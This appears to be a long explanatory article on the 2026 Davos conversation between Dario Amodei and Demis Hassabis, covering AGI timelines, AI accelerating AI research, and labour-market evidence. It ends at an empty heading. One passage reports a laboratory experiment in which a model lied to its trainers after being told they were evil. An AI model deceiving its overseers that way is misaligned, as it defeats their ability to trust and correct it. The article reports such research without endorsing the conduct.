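# "The Day After AGI": Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis at Davos, January 2026

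## The session, its speakers and what they had predicted a year earlier

"The Day After AGI" was a half-hour public conversation at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, on 20 January 2026. The speakers were Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Both men are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means a machine that can do any mental work a person can. Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, moderated, and the Forum streamed the session live.

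Minton Beddoes had interviewed the same two men in Paris in February 2025, and they had not shared a stage since. She began by asking each whether he stood by the forecast he had made in Paris. She then covered the race between the companies, jobs, the public mood, China and the danger of AI that deceives its makers, which left about two minutes for the audience.

The only audience question came from Philip, co-founder of Starcloud, a company building data centres in space. He asked about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that so large a galaxy shows no sign of other intelligent life. He considered it the strongest argument for "doomerism", the view that AI catastrophe is inevitable or the likeliest outcome. Hassabis disagreed. He said that if AI had wiped out its makers elsewhere, we should be able to see the AIs, or at least the structures they built. He guessed that the really improbable step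 in the development of intelligent life was the evolution of multicellular life, which humanity's ancestors took long ago. His reply is an argument against the idea that runaway machines have spread through space. It is weaker against the idea that civilisations destroy themselves with weapons built using AI, since that would leave nothing to see.

Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), a session record from the Diplo foundation's news service, gives the session's time as 12:30 to 13:00. Digital Watch's *World Economic Forum Annual Meeting 2026 at Davos* states that these times are in UTC. The start time matches the 1.30 pm local start given in the programme preview on the World Economic Forum's *Davos 2026* (2026) podcast.

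Three transcripts of the session are available. The World Economic Forum published one made by speech-recognition software, which contains errors such as "Darren" for "Dario" at one point and "36 sections" for "36 seconds". Digital Watch has another. Gee (2026) tidied the wording for a newsletter, *Letters #314/315*, and printed the Paris conversation alongside. That version is the easiest to read but the least literal. It omits, for instance, Minton Beddoes's interruption "Well, you could just slow down."

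The summary above Digital Watch's transcript contains errors. It states that both men called for limits on chip sales to China, but only Amodei talked about chips. It also attributes to Amodei Hassabis's remark that slower progress "would be better for the world".

### The two companies

Hassabis trained as a neuroscientist before co-founding DeepMind. He sold it to Google in January 2014, turning down a higher offer from Mark Zuckerberg, according to Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026). DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Amodei, who also has a background in neuroscience, worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, before co-founding Anthropic, which makes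 the Claude models.

The two speakers' companies were in quite different commercial positions. Minton Beddoes recalled that a year earlier people had thought Google DeepMind was lagging behind OpenAI. By January 2026 OpenAI had declared a "code red", an internal alarm over the competition, and Hassabis could point to the Gemini 3 model and the Gemini app's growing market share. He called his laboratory the engine room of Google, which was getting faster at putting new models into its products.

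Anthropic had no parent company to fund it and was raising money at a valuation that Minton Beddoes called extraordinary. She asked Amodei about the worry that independent model makers would not last until the revenue came in. He replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025. He argued that more computing power makes a model more capable, that a more capable model earns more, and that both relationships had so far been exponential. He added that it would be "crazy" if revenue kept growing at that rate.

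That answer affects how to read Amodei's forecasts. If revenue follows capability, a company that must keep raising money has good reason to expect capability to rise quickly, and to say so in public. Hassabis, with Google's income behind him, depended less on any particular date. This is a reason to check Amodei's dates against events, but hardly a reason to assume they are wrong. He also said things on stage that he didn't need to say to raise money, including that he would prefer Hassabis's slower timetable.

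### AGI and "powerful AI"

The two men use different terms for what they are building, with slightly different meanings. In Paris Hassabis defined AGI as "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can". He uses the whole human range as the standard because the human mind is the only known general intelligence. At Davos he said that he also counts working robotics, or "physical AI", as part of AGI, and he described coming up with the question or the theory as the highest form of scientific creativity, much harder than solving a problem somebody has already posed.

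Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI". He defined it in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about the good that AI might do, and repeated the definition in full in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, from biology to writing. It can use everything a person working remotely can use, including video, a keyboard and the internet. It can work on its own on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when a good employee would. The computers used to train it can run millions of copies, which can work separately or together, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

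A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. One that could direct a thousand laboratories over the internet but could not make a robot clear a dinner table would count as Amodei's powerful AI but not as AGI in Hassabis's sense. A single robot with an ordinary person's full range of abilities, working at an ordinary person's speed, might satisfy a plain reading of Hassabis's words but fall far short of Amodei's definition.

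Amodei and Hassabis are probably closer on creativity than they sound. Amodei's examples are mostly of finished work, such as proofs of unsolved theorems and very good novels. But scientists rarely win a Nobel Prize without having asked a good question, so his standard may implicitly include the ability to ask good questions, which Hassabis requires. They differ more clearly on whether AGI must include physical abilities, and this affects their predicted dates. Robots need hardware, which takes time to build and test, so two people who agreed on every technical fact could still give different years for the arrival of "AGI" if only one of them counted robotics as part of it.

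Others at the World Economic Forum defined AGI differently. Introducing the podcast version of the session, Benjamin Larsen, who leads AI safety work at the Forum, gave the working definition used by its expert council on AGI: a system that performs tasks needing human-like cognition across a range of digital settings. This is roughly Amodei's remote worker, but without the requirement of genius-level ability. Eric Xing, president of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, had a more demanding view, which he gave on another Davos panel the same day. *Live from Davos 2026* (Markovitz, Letzing and colleagues, 2026) reported that Xing called today's AI a limited, language-based form of intelligence. He said real progress would take new architectures and eventually physical and social intelligence, and that "we are very far from there".

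### What they said in Paris

The earlier conversation took place around the AI Action Summit, which France hosted on 10 and 11 February 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that 80 countries were expected to send representatives, with US Vice President JD Vance among the most senior. Vance spoke on the second day, and Minton Beddoes told her guests that his "very feisty speech" had come "yesterday", so the conversation was most likely on 12 February.

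She asked first about dates. Amodei described a model that could do everything a human can do at the level of a Nobel laureate, across many fields. It could do anything a person can do remotely, on tasks lasting from minutes to months. He guessed it would arrive in 2026 or 2027. When Minton Beddoes repeated this forecast at Davos, she left out the word "remotely", which made it sound broader than it was.

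Hassabis said he and Amodei did not disagree much. He saw a 50% chance of AGI within five years, so perhaps by the end of the decade.

In a written statement on the summit that week, issued through Anthropic, Amodei expected the country of geniuses "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". His near certainty about 2030 was a much stronger claim than the guess he had offered on stage. It was also stronger than the forecast from Hassabis, who gave his own kind of AI even odds of existing by then.

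Hassabis said "the big question" was how anyone would know that AGI had arrived, and he offered two tests. The first was whether an AI could have invented general relativity when Einstein did, with the information Einstein had. The second was whether an AI could invent a game as beautiful as Go. AlphaGo had only played Go, though its famous 37th move in one game against the champion Lee Sedol surprised expert players.

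Both tests are meant to measure the ability he thinks is missing, which is to originate something. Neither is easy to run. A fair trial of the relativity test would need a model trained on nothing written after 1915, because the training data of any ordinary model includes Einstein's work. The Go test depends on human judges, and people have had many centuries to come to admire Go.

Minton Beddoes also asked whether AI clever enough to train the next genius-level AI would give whoever built it first an unassailable lead. Amodei took this as a question about countries. He feared that an authoritarian state might build such an AI before the democracies did and threaten "everything that we hold dear".

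Hassabis hoped for a "CERN for AGI", an international research collaboration on the last few steps towards the first AGIs. CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund and run together. He also wanted a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to monitor AI projects, especially the riskier ones. Ideally something like the United Nations would do the governing, he said, but the state of world politics made that look impossible.

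Amodei agreed that a handful of people should not make decisions this big. Each of his own decisions felt "balanced on the edge of a knife", because building too slowly could let authoritarian countries win and building too fast could let the technology get out of hand. Neither man explained how rival governments would come to share their most valuable research. At Davos, Minton Beddoes told Amodei that a CERN-like body was "a million years from where we are".

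The Paris summit had given them little encouragement. In his statement, Amodei called it a "missed opportunity" and named three subjects for the next one: keeping democracies in the lead, the security risks of AI, and the coming economic disruption. On stage he contrasted Paris with the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where governments had discussed such risks.

Minton Beddoes wondered whether anything short of a disaster would change minds, since it took the Second World War to produce the United Nations. Amodei hoped that laboratory evidence could. Anthropic's researchers had trained a model to have friendly, pro-human values, then told it that the people at Anthropic who trained it were secretly evil, and it began lying to them. He took this as a sign of how unpredictable such systems are, but said that persuading the world would take evidence "10 times stronger", which might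 not exist because nobody yet knew how real the risks were.

At the end she asked each man what to watch for over the following year. Hassabis expected agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, to come into everyday use. In the longer term, he hoped for systems that could propose an interesting mathematical conjecture as well as prove one.

Amodei said he would test his dates by looking at coding and at whether models could do AI research. His dates would be on track if, by the end of 2025, the industry was "increasing by 50% or even doubling the total factor productivity of producing AI systems". If progress was "a lot slower than that", he would "definitely shift" towards thinking there was a substantial chance that Hassabis's view was more accurate.

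Economists use total factor productivity to measure how productively an economy or an industry combines capital and labour. It is the A in the usual formula, Y = A × F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. In AI, the capital is mostly computing power and the labour is mostly researchers and engineers, so a 50% rise in A means 50% more progress from the same chips and people.

That is a demanding standard. Suppose that writing code made up a third of the total cost of producing a new model, including computing, and that AI did all of it for free. The same budget would produce one and a half times as many models, a 50% gain in productivity. To double productivity, AI would have to eliminate half of the total cost. Even very fast coding could therefore fail to double it if most of the money went on chips.

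The test has weaknesses. Y is hard to measure because there is no agreed unit for progress in AI, and Amodei did not say what he would conclude from a gain of, say, 30%. Even a clear failure would only have moved him towards Hassabis's view, which he called "still quite aggressive". But it was a checkable commitment with a deadline, which most AGI forecasts don't offer. The deadline passed twenty days before the Davos session, and Minton Beddoes did not bring it up.

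She asked instead about his new essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, and Amodei previewed it for the audience. The essay, which he published on 26 January 2026, sets out the risks of powerful AI and the beginnings of a "battle plan" against them.

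## How soon AGI would come, and whether AI could build the next AI

Minton Beddoes began by reminding Amodei that he had forecast Nobel-level AI for 2026 or 2027. Amodei replied that he didn't think this would "turn out to be that far off". Later in the session he guessed that AI "better than humans at everything" was one to two years away (early 2027 to early 2028), or maybe a little longer. His range no longer included 2026, but its late end had hardly moved since Paris.

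Amodei expected it so soon because of a feedback loop. AI companies build models that are good at coding and AI research, then use them to produce the next generation faster. That generation is better still at both, so the one after it comes even sooner. Amodei said some Anthropic engineers had already stopped writing code and only edited what the model wrote. He thought models might be six to 12 months from doing "most, maybe all" of a software engineer's work from end to end. After that, the timing depended on how fast the loop closed. He could easily imagine this taking a few years but found it very hard to see how it could take longer.

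Kahn (2026), in the Fortune article *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reported a less hedged version of the forecast. According to the article, Amodei told a Davos audience that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach Nobel-level research in several fields within two. On stage with Hassabis, he had said "might" and "most, maybe all". If a model did 80% of engineers' work in January 2027, what he said in that session would be borne out, but the Fortune version would be wrong.

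Amodei and Hassabis used "closing the loop" to mean AI systems building the next AI systems without human involvement. Minton Beddoes called this the crux of the "winner-takes-all" view, on which whoever closes the loop first gains a growing lead over everyone else. On the World Economic Forum's podcast, Benjamin Larsen confused the term by defining it as AI systems that act, observe the results and adapt. His definition would include an ordinary AI agent that books a flight, notices the wrong date and rebooks, even though this doesn't improve any AI model.

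### What AI cannot speed up

Amodei said AI can't speed up every part of the loop he described. He named chips, chip manufacturing and the time a model takes to train.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a new model takes 12 months, with seven spent on coding and research and five on waiting for chips and training runs. If AI makes the coding and research ten times faster, those seven months shrink to 0.7 and the whole cycle takes 5.7 months, which is 2.1 times faster. Even if coding and research took no time, the other five months would remain, so the cycle could never run more than 2.4 times faster. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster.

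To double the pace of progress in this example, AI would have to make coding and research seven times faster. Published guesses about the real figure vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that progress would double if researchers worked about five times faster, and cites a figure of around eight from a rival model. Anthropic estimated that doubling would take roughly ten times the gain it was seeing. Redwood's author took this to mean a speedup of about 40 times and found that hard to believe.

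The five months in the example could change, though. AI might discover training methods that need less computing, which would shorten the part it supposedly can't affect. It might also generate so many ideas that they have to wait for the same chips.

### Hassabis's doubts

Hassabis could "definitely see" the loop working in coding and mathematics, which are verifiable domains, meaning a person or a computer can check an answer quickly and easily. A model can make thousands of attempts at a program and learn from whether each one passes its tests. In chemistry or physics, somebody may have to run an experiment to check an answer, which takes longer.

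He also thought today's systems might lack "one or two missing ingredients", above all the ability to ask good questions as well as answer them. Because he counts robotics as part of AGI, the loop would also involve physical hardware, which might limit its speed. In messier fields, he said, "you may need AGI itself" to close the loop. If so, the loop can't be the route to AGI in those fields, because it would work only after AGI had arrived.

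Kahn reported that Hassabis listed several gaps in a later talk that week: learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. The list is longer than "one or two", although a single advance might fill more than one gap.

Amodei shares a little of this doubt. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said his remaining uncertainty, even over ten years, was about tasks whose results can't be checked quickly, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR. But he said models were already applying skills from verifiable tasks to other tasks. If he turned out to be wrong, he said, they would master all verifiable tasks but only some of the others.

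The two men differ more on continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. Hassabis listed it among the problems researchers would need to solve if self-improvement did not "deliver the goods on its own". Amodei told Patel that a model could probably get most of the way without it. He gave the example of a coding model, which reads the whole codebase at the start of a job and picks up in minutes what might take a new employee six months. Patel objected that programming is unusual because so much of what a programmer needs is written down. His own video editors spend months learning his tastes, which aren't written down in any file. Amodei answered that a capable enough model could study the history of edits, read viewers' reactions and ask the staff. He also saw a good chance that researchers would solve continual learning within a year or two.

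Hassabis gave two timelines that do not quite match. He told Minton Beddoes he was on "the same kind of timeline" as before, which she had just summarized as a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. Later he spoke of "five to 10 years", which from January 2026 means 2031 to 2036. The decade ends in 2030 at the latest, so under the first timeline AGI is as likely as not to arrive before that range begins. He may have been rounding. The 50% figure is the better one to judge him by, because it has a date and a probability.

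### LeCun's stronger objection

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, went much further at another Davos event. Kahn reported his view that large language models (LLMs), the technology behind all the leading AI systems, will never reach humanlike intelligence. He argues that planning means predicting the consequences of your actions, which requires a world model, an internal model of how your surroundings behave. He thinks LLMs cannot build one. He said this is why we have systems that pass the bar exam and write code but no domestic robots or fully self-driving cars. LeCun had left Meta in November 2025 to found a company that trains world models on video, so he too had a commercial interest in his forecast.

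His robots and cars count against AGI as Hassabis defines it. They count for much less against Amodei's "powerful AI", which needs no body.

The weak step is the claim that LLMs cannot plan. An agent editing a large program has to anticipate what each change will do, and it can run the program to find out. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the company's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Either LLMs learn a good enough model of the software world from text and code, or they can manage long tasks without one. Success with software doesn't show that LLMs could run a household robot.

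Another reply to LeCun draws on Amodei's loop. If LLMs become good at AI research, they could help invent whatever architecture LeCun thinks they lack, so he could be right about the limits of LLMs and still wrong about how long AGI will take.

### Amodei's Paris test

In Paris, Amodei had said that his dates would be on track if the productivity of AI development was rising by 50% or more by the end of 2025. His later figures imply that the rise was between 5% and 20%. He told Patel in February 2026 that coding models were giving "maybe, I don't know, a 15-20% total factor speed up", compared with about 5% six months earlier, which was too little to notice.

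His February estimate covers only the help from coding models, whereas total factor productivity can rise for other reasons. But he had offered the test as a way of judging AI's contribution to code and research, so the estimate is the right figure to compare with it. The estimate is also a guess, and Patel had just reminded him of a 2025 study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI tools but got about 20% less done. Amodei replied that the gains inside Anthropic were "really unambiguous", arguing that a company under such commercial pressure had no time to fool itself. If his estimate was still too high, he missed the target by more than it suggests.

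Amodei had promised that a result this far short would shift him towards Hassabis's view, and it did, somewhat. In February 2025 he had written that powerful AI would almost certainly arrive by 2030. A year later he told Patel there was a 90% chance of it within ten years, though later in the interview he said 95% or 99%. He still had a "hunch", which he put at about 50/50, that it would take one to two years, "maybe more like one to three".

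The speed-up seems to have come in 2026 instead. From August to October, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic using internal company data, test scores for unreleased models and staff interviews. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, although it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause.

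If the pace of progress doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone sped up progress by about 80%, well above Amodei's 50%. If the pace rose by only 30%, METR's low figure, AI's contribution would be 24%. So Anthropic probably passed the test about ten months late, but may not have passed it at all. The measures also differ, since Amodei's test concerned the productivity of the whole industry.

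Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

Progress can also accelerate for other reasons. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best scores on its index of AI capabilities began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. That was well before anyone credited AI with doing much AI research. METR was therefore comparing 2026 with a period when progress was already fast.

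Anthropic's own statements moved in the same direction. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company did not believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. By early November it was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

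### The coding forecast

Amodei's forecast of six to 12 months for software engineering meant between July 2026 and January 2027, so the period had not ended by early December. He had loosened the forecast weeks after Davos, when he told Patel that he expected end-to-end coding in "one or two years".

Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) took that figure from Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026. It also reported that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. But Amodei had told Patel that writing 90% of the lines was "a very weak criterion". The later stages he described were 100% of the lines, then 90% of engineers' whole tasks, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos, and then all of today's tasks. His Davos forecast concerned these later stages, and Anthropic's engineers were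 still directing and reviewing the work.

Writing 45 times as much code also doesn't mean making 45 times as much progress. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has modelled how much faster coding can raise output. If coding takes half of an engineer's time and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to build, output could only double even if coding took no time. If output rises far more than that, people must be spending much less effort on each piece of code, and some of that code may be worth little.

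FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark launched in October 2026 by the coding-agent company Cognition, comes closer to testing whole tasks. It grades whether a project's maintainer would accept an AI-written change. The best score in Anthropic's November comparison was 49.1%, by Claude Fable 5.2. This does not mean that AI can do half of an engineer's job, because benchmark tasks are not a fair sample of an engineer's week. Still, a model whose changes fail about half the time needs an engineer to catch the failures. On this evidence, doing "most" of an engineer's work was within reach for AI by January, but doing "all" of it was not.

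### How much AI research AI was doing

Building the next AI takes research as well as coding. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the most direct figure for research. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. Even so, such a large increase in six months is hard to attribute to measurement error.

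OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports uneven results. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help about 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. All of these steps would have to work for AI to build the next AI without humans.

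Researchers have also tried to measure judgement, which is closer to what Hassabis thought was missing. Anthropic used records of real research sessions and asked its models to continue from just before a researcher took a wrong turn. Claude Mythos Preview chose a better continuation than the researcher had in 64% of these cases, up from 51% for an earlier model in November 2025, according to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*. The choice of cases favours the model, since the researcher had gone wrong in every one. Anthropic added that Claude had not yet shown the taste to choose which problems matter most.

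Consistent with this, METR found that the speed-up at Anthropic came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although staff described "signs of life".

So in late 2026 AI was helping to build the next AI, with people still involved. Whether the process keeps accelerating depends on its slow parts. In the 12-month example, a company that had already doubled its pace would be close to its limit. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. He concluded that simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away. That assumes no bottleneck will appear later, which METR's finding cannot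 guarantee.

### Later statements on timing

By autumn, Amodei was writing less about when powerful AI would arrive than about how to slow it down. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. At Davos, this feedback loop had been his reason for expecting powerful AI within a few years. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legal speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement".

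OpenAI was aiming to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, just after the end of the range Amodei gave at Davos and well before the end of the decade. The system would work under human supervision, so even meeting that goal would not close the loop in the sense that Hassabis and Amodei meant.

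## What would happen to jobs, income and purpose

Amodei's best-known forecast about work first appeared in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* on 28 May 2025. According to the article, AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The wording is the reporters' paraphrase of what Amodei said in an interview.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei himself wrote that AI "could displace" half of these jobs in one to five years. Later in the essay he called the same jobs "disrupted", which is a weaker claim. A law firm whose juniors now check AI drafts has changed their jobs, but it hasn't eliminated any unless it stops hiring juniors. At Davos, Amodei accepted Minton Beddoes's wording that half of the jobs could be "gone", so that is the fairest claim to test.

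In Fortune's report from Davos, Kahn wrote that Amodei had said 50% of white-collar jobs would disappear within five years. Kahn's version changes "could" to "would" and leaves out "entry-level", which makes the claim much broader by including experienced accountants, lawyers and managers.

Amodei said on stage that he would stick with "one to five years as of six months ago". He had made that forecast in an interview almost eight months earlier, not six, so it covers May 2026 to May 2030.

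### What each man expected

Minton Beddoes said AI had not yet had any discernible effect on the labour market. US unemployment had risen, but the studies she had seen attributed the rise to companies hiring too many people after the pandemic. She asked Hassabis whether new jobs would replace the old ones, as economists have always argued. Cheaper production leaves customers with money to spend on other things, which somebody has to supply. Economists use the term "lump-of-labour fallacy" for the contrary belief that there is a fixed amount of work, so a job done by a machine is one fewer for people.

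Hassabis expected this normal pattern to hold for about five years and to bring new jobs that might be more valuable and more meaningful. He thought junior jobs and internships might see the first effects in 2026, and said he could perhaps already feel hiring slowing. He would tell undergraduates to become "unbelievably proficient" with AI tools, which might help them more than a traditional internship.

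Amodei said he had never claimed that AI was already taking jobs in 2025. By January 2026 he thought he could see this beginning in software, and he could foresee Anthropic needing fewer junior and then fewer mid-level staff.

Amodei also raised an apparent mismatch between two of his forecasts: that AI might be better than humans at everything within one or two years, and that half of junior office jobs would take up to five years to disappear. He explained that companies take time to replace people, and that workers adapt by moving to other jobs, as farmers' descendants moved to factories and then offices. He feared that AI would keep improving until it overwhelmed their ability to adapt. He suggested that Hassabis might be saying the same thing with later dates. That is a fair reading of Hassabis's view of the next few years, but Hassabis said only that the period after AGI would be "uncharted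 territory", not that adaptation would fail.

### Why AI might differ from farm machinery

In his essay, Amodei uses farming to explain how labour markets usually adjust to automation. The first machines made farmers better at parts of their job, and their wages rose. Later machines did most of the job, which made the farmers' remaining work more valuable. If a machine does 90% of the work, a farmer can spend all day on the other 10% and produce ten times as much. Farm employment collapsed only when machines did almost everything, and by then people could find other work.

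He would bet "pretty strongly" against AI following the same path. One reason is that AI is improving faster than people can retrain. It may also disrupt several fields at once, so a graduate who can't find work in finance may not be able to turn to consulting or law, which need similar abilities. People usually keep their jobs by doing whatever the machine does badly, but AI companies look for these gaps and train the next model to close them, often within months. Finally, he thinks AI is advancing from lower to higher levels of ability, so it may first displace people of lower intellectual ability, whom retraining can't easily help.

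Amodei acknowledges that speed alone would only make the transition more painful. The case for lasting job loss depends mostly on how many kinds of work AI can do. He accepts that new kinds of work will appear but expects AI to be able to do them too, so he isn't committing the lump-of-labour fallacy.

The best economic reply is comparative advantage, the principle that people can still trade profitably with someone who is better at everything. Suppose an AI is 1,000 times as fast as a person at writing reports and 100 times as fast at answering calls. It makes sense for the person to answer the calls. But if an hour of the AI's time costs a dollar, an hour of the person's calls saves only a cent. Comparative advantage therefore guarantees people useful work but not a wage they can live on. Amodei adds that at such ratios even tiny transaction costs could make hiring people pointless. People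 could earn more if computing stayed scarce, because an hour of the AI's time would then cost far more.

Amodei's view of job loss probably changed little between January and June 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, quoted him saying in May that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10% of the job" and becomes far more productive, and treated this as a more moderate position. But the January essay had already used the same arithmetic to describe a phase that ends once machines do nearly everything. In June Amodei said that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

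### How fast the jobs would have to go

Losing half of all entry-level white-collar jobs over five years means losing about 13% of the remaining jobs each year, compared with 50% if the loss happened in one year.

Even the slow end of Amodei's forecast is at least seven times as fast as the decline of farm work. He said at Davos that 80% of people used to farm. He writes in his essay that 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and that 1–2% of the workforce can now do the work that once took most of it. Living on a farm isn't the same as working on one, so the comparison is rough. On those figures, the share fell by about 1.5–1.8% a year, halving roughly every 40 years. Forty years is about the length of a working life, so much of the change could happen as farmers' children chose other work.

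Entry-level jobs can disappear quickly without mass layoffs, though, because people don't stay in them for long. If the typical junior stays four years, a quarter of the posts fall vacant each year. A company that fills only half of those vacancies cuts its junior staff by 12.5% a year without dismissing anyone. Shontell (2026) reports in *CEOs at Davos were split on how bad the AI job wipeout* that Bill McDermott, chief executive of the software company ServiceNow, described a policy at Davos of retraining staff instead of laying them off. Such a policy protects people who already have jobs but doesn't help graduates looking for their first one.

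### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence comes from the records of the payroll company ADP, which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. The records cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time US workers a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by "exposure", meaning how many of an occupation's tasks AI could help with or do.

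Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the three least exposed groups it rose by about 10%. Young workers' employment in the most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and firms adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people.

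Post-pandemic over-hiring could explain part of this, because exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT. But by November 2022 exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to the others, and the new gap opened after that. The gap also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations, where over-hiring is an obvious explanation. The declines occurred mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, which we wouldn't expect from over-hiring.

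The study does not prove, or claim to prove, that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks after adjusting for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' summary of the work, adds that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how the analysis is set up.

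One of their results counts against Hassabis's advice about internships. Employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge learned from textbooks and written procedures, but rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice and mentoring. An internship is one of the main ways to start gaining that practical knowledge, and an AI tool may be a poor substitute.

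A US Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), found a similar pattern among new graduates. For those with the most AI-exposed degrees, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

### Why unemployment has not risen

Other studies have found little or no effect. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers using the government's monthly household survey. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not spike, nor did it rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching raised the rate by almost two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

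Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes how researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale measured changes in the mix of occupations across the whole workforce since ChatGPT's launch. They reasoned that mass automation would shrink the jobs most at risk, but found that the mix was broadly stable. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* reports that the lab's update of 14 October 2026 again found no link between AI use and employment or unemployment.

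Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. According to Lichtenberg, McCrory found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year, though he saw weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI. His finding deserves some weight because it undercuts his chief executive's warnings.

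These results conflict less than they seem to. The payroll study also found no economy-wide displacement, and total employment in its sample rose by about 6%. Young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, so a large change for them barely affects a national average. Unemployment figures also don't count a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but took a job in a shop, and moves like that would explain the fall in earnings that the Census Bureau found. Household surveys reach relatively few recent graduates, so they can easily miss a modest effect.

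The national figures are certainly far from what Axios reported. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put US unemployment at 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier. The fall is less encouraging than it sounds, because the labour force had shrunk by about 1 million and slightly fewer people had jobs. Still, unemployment of 10% would mean about 10 million more people out of work.

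Productivity should also rise if AI is replacing a lot of labour, because companies would produce as much with fewer people. Jason Furman, a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026).

### What would settle the forecast

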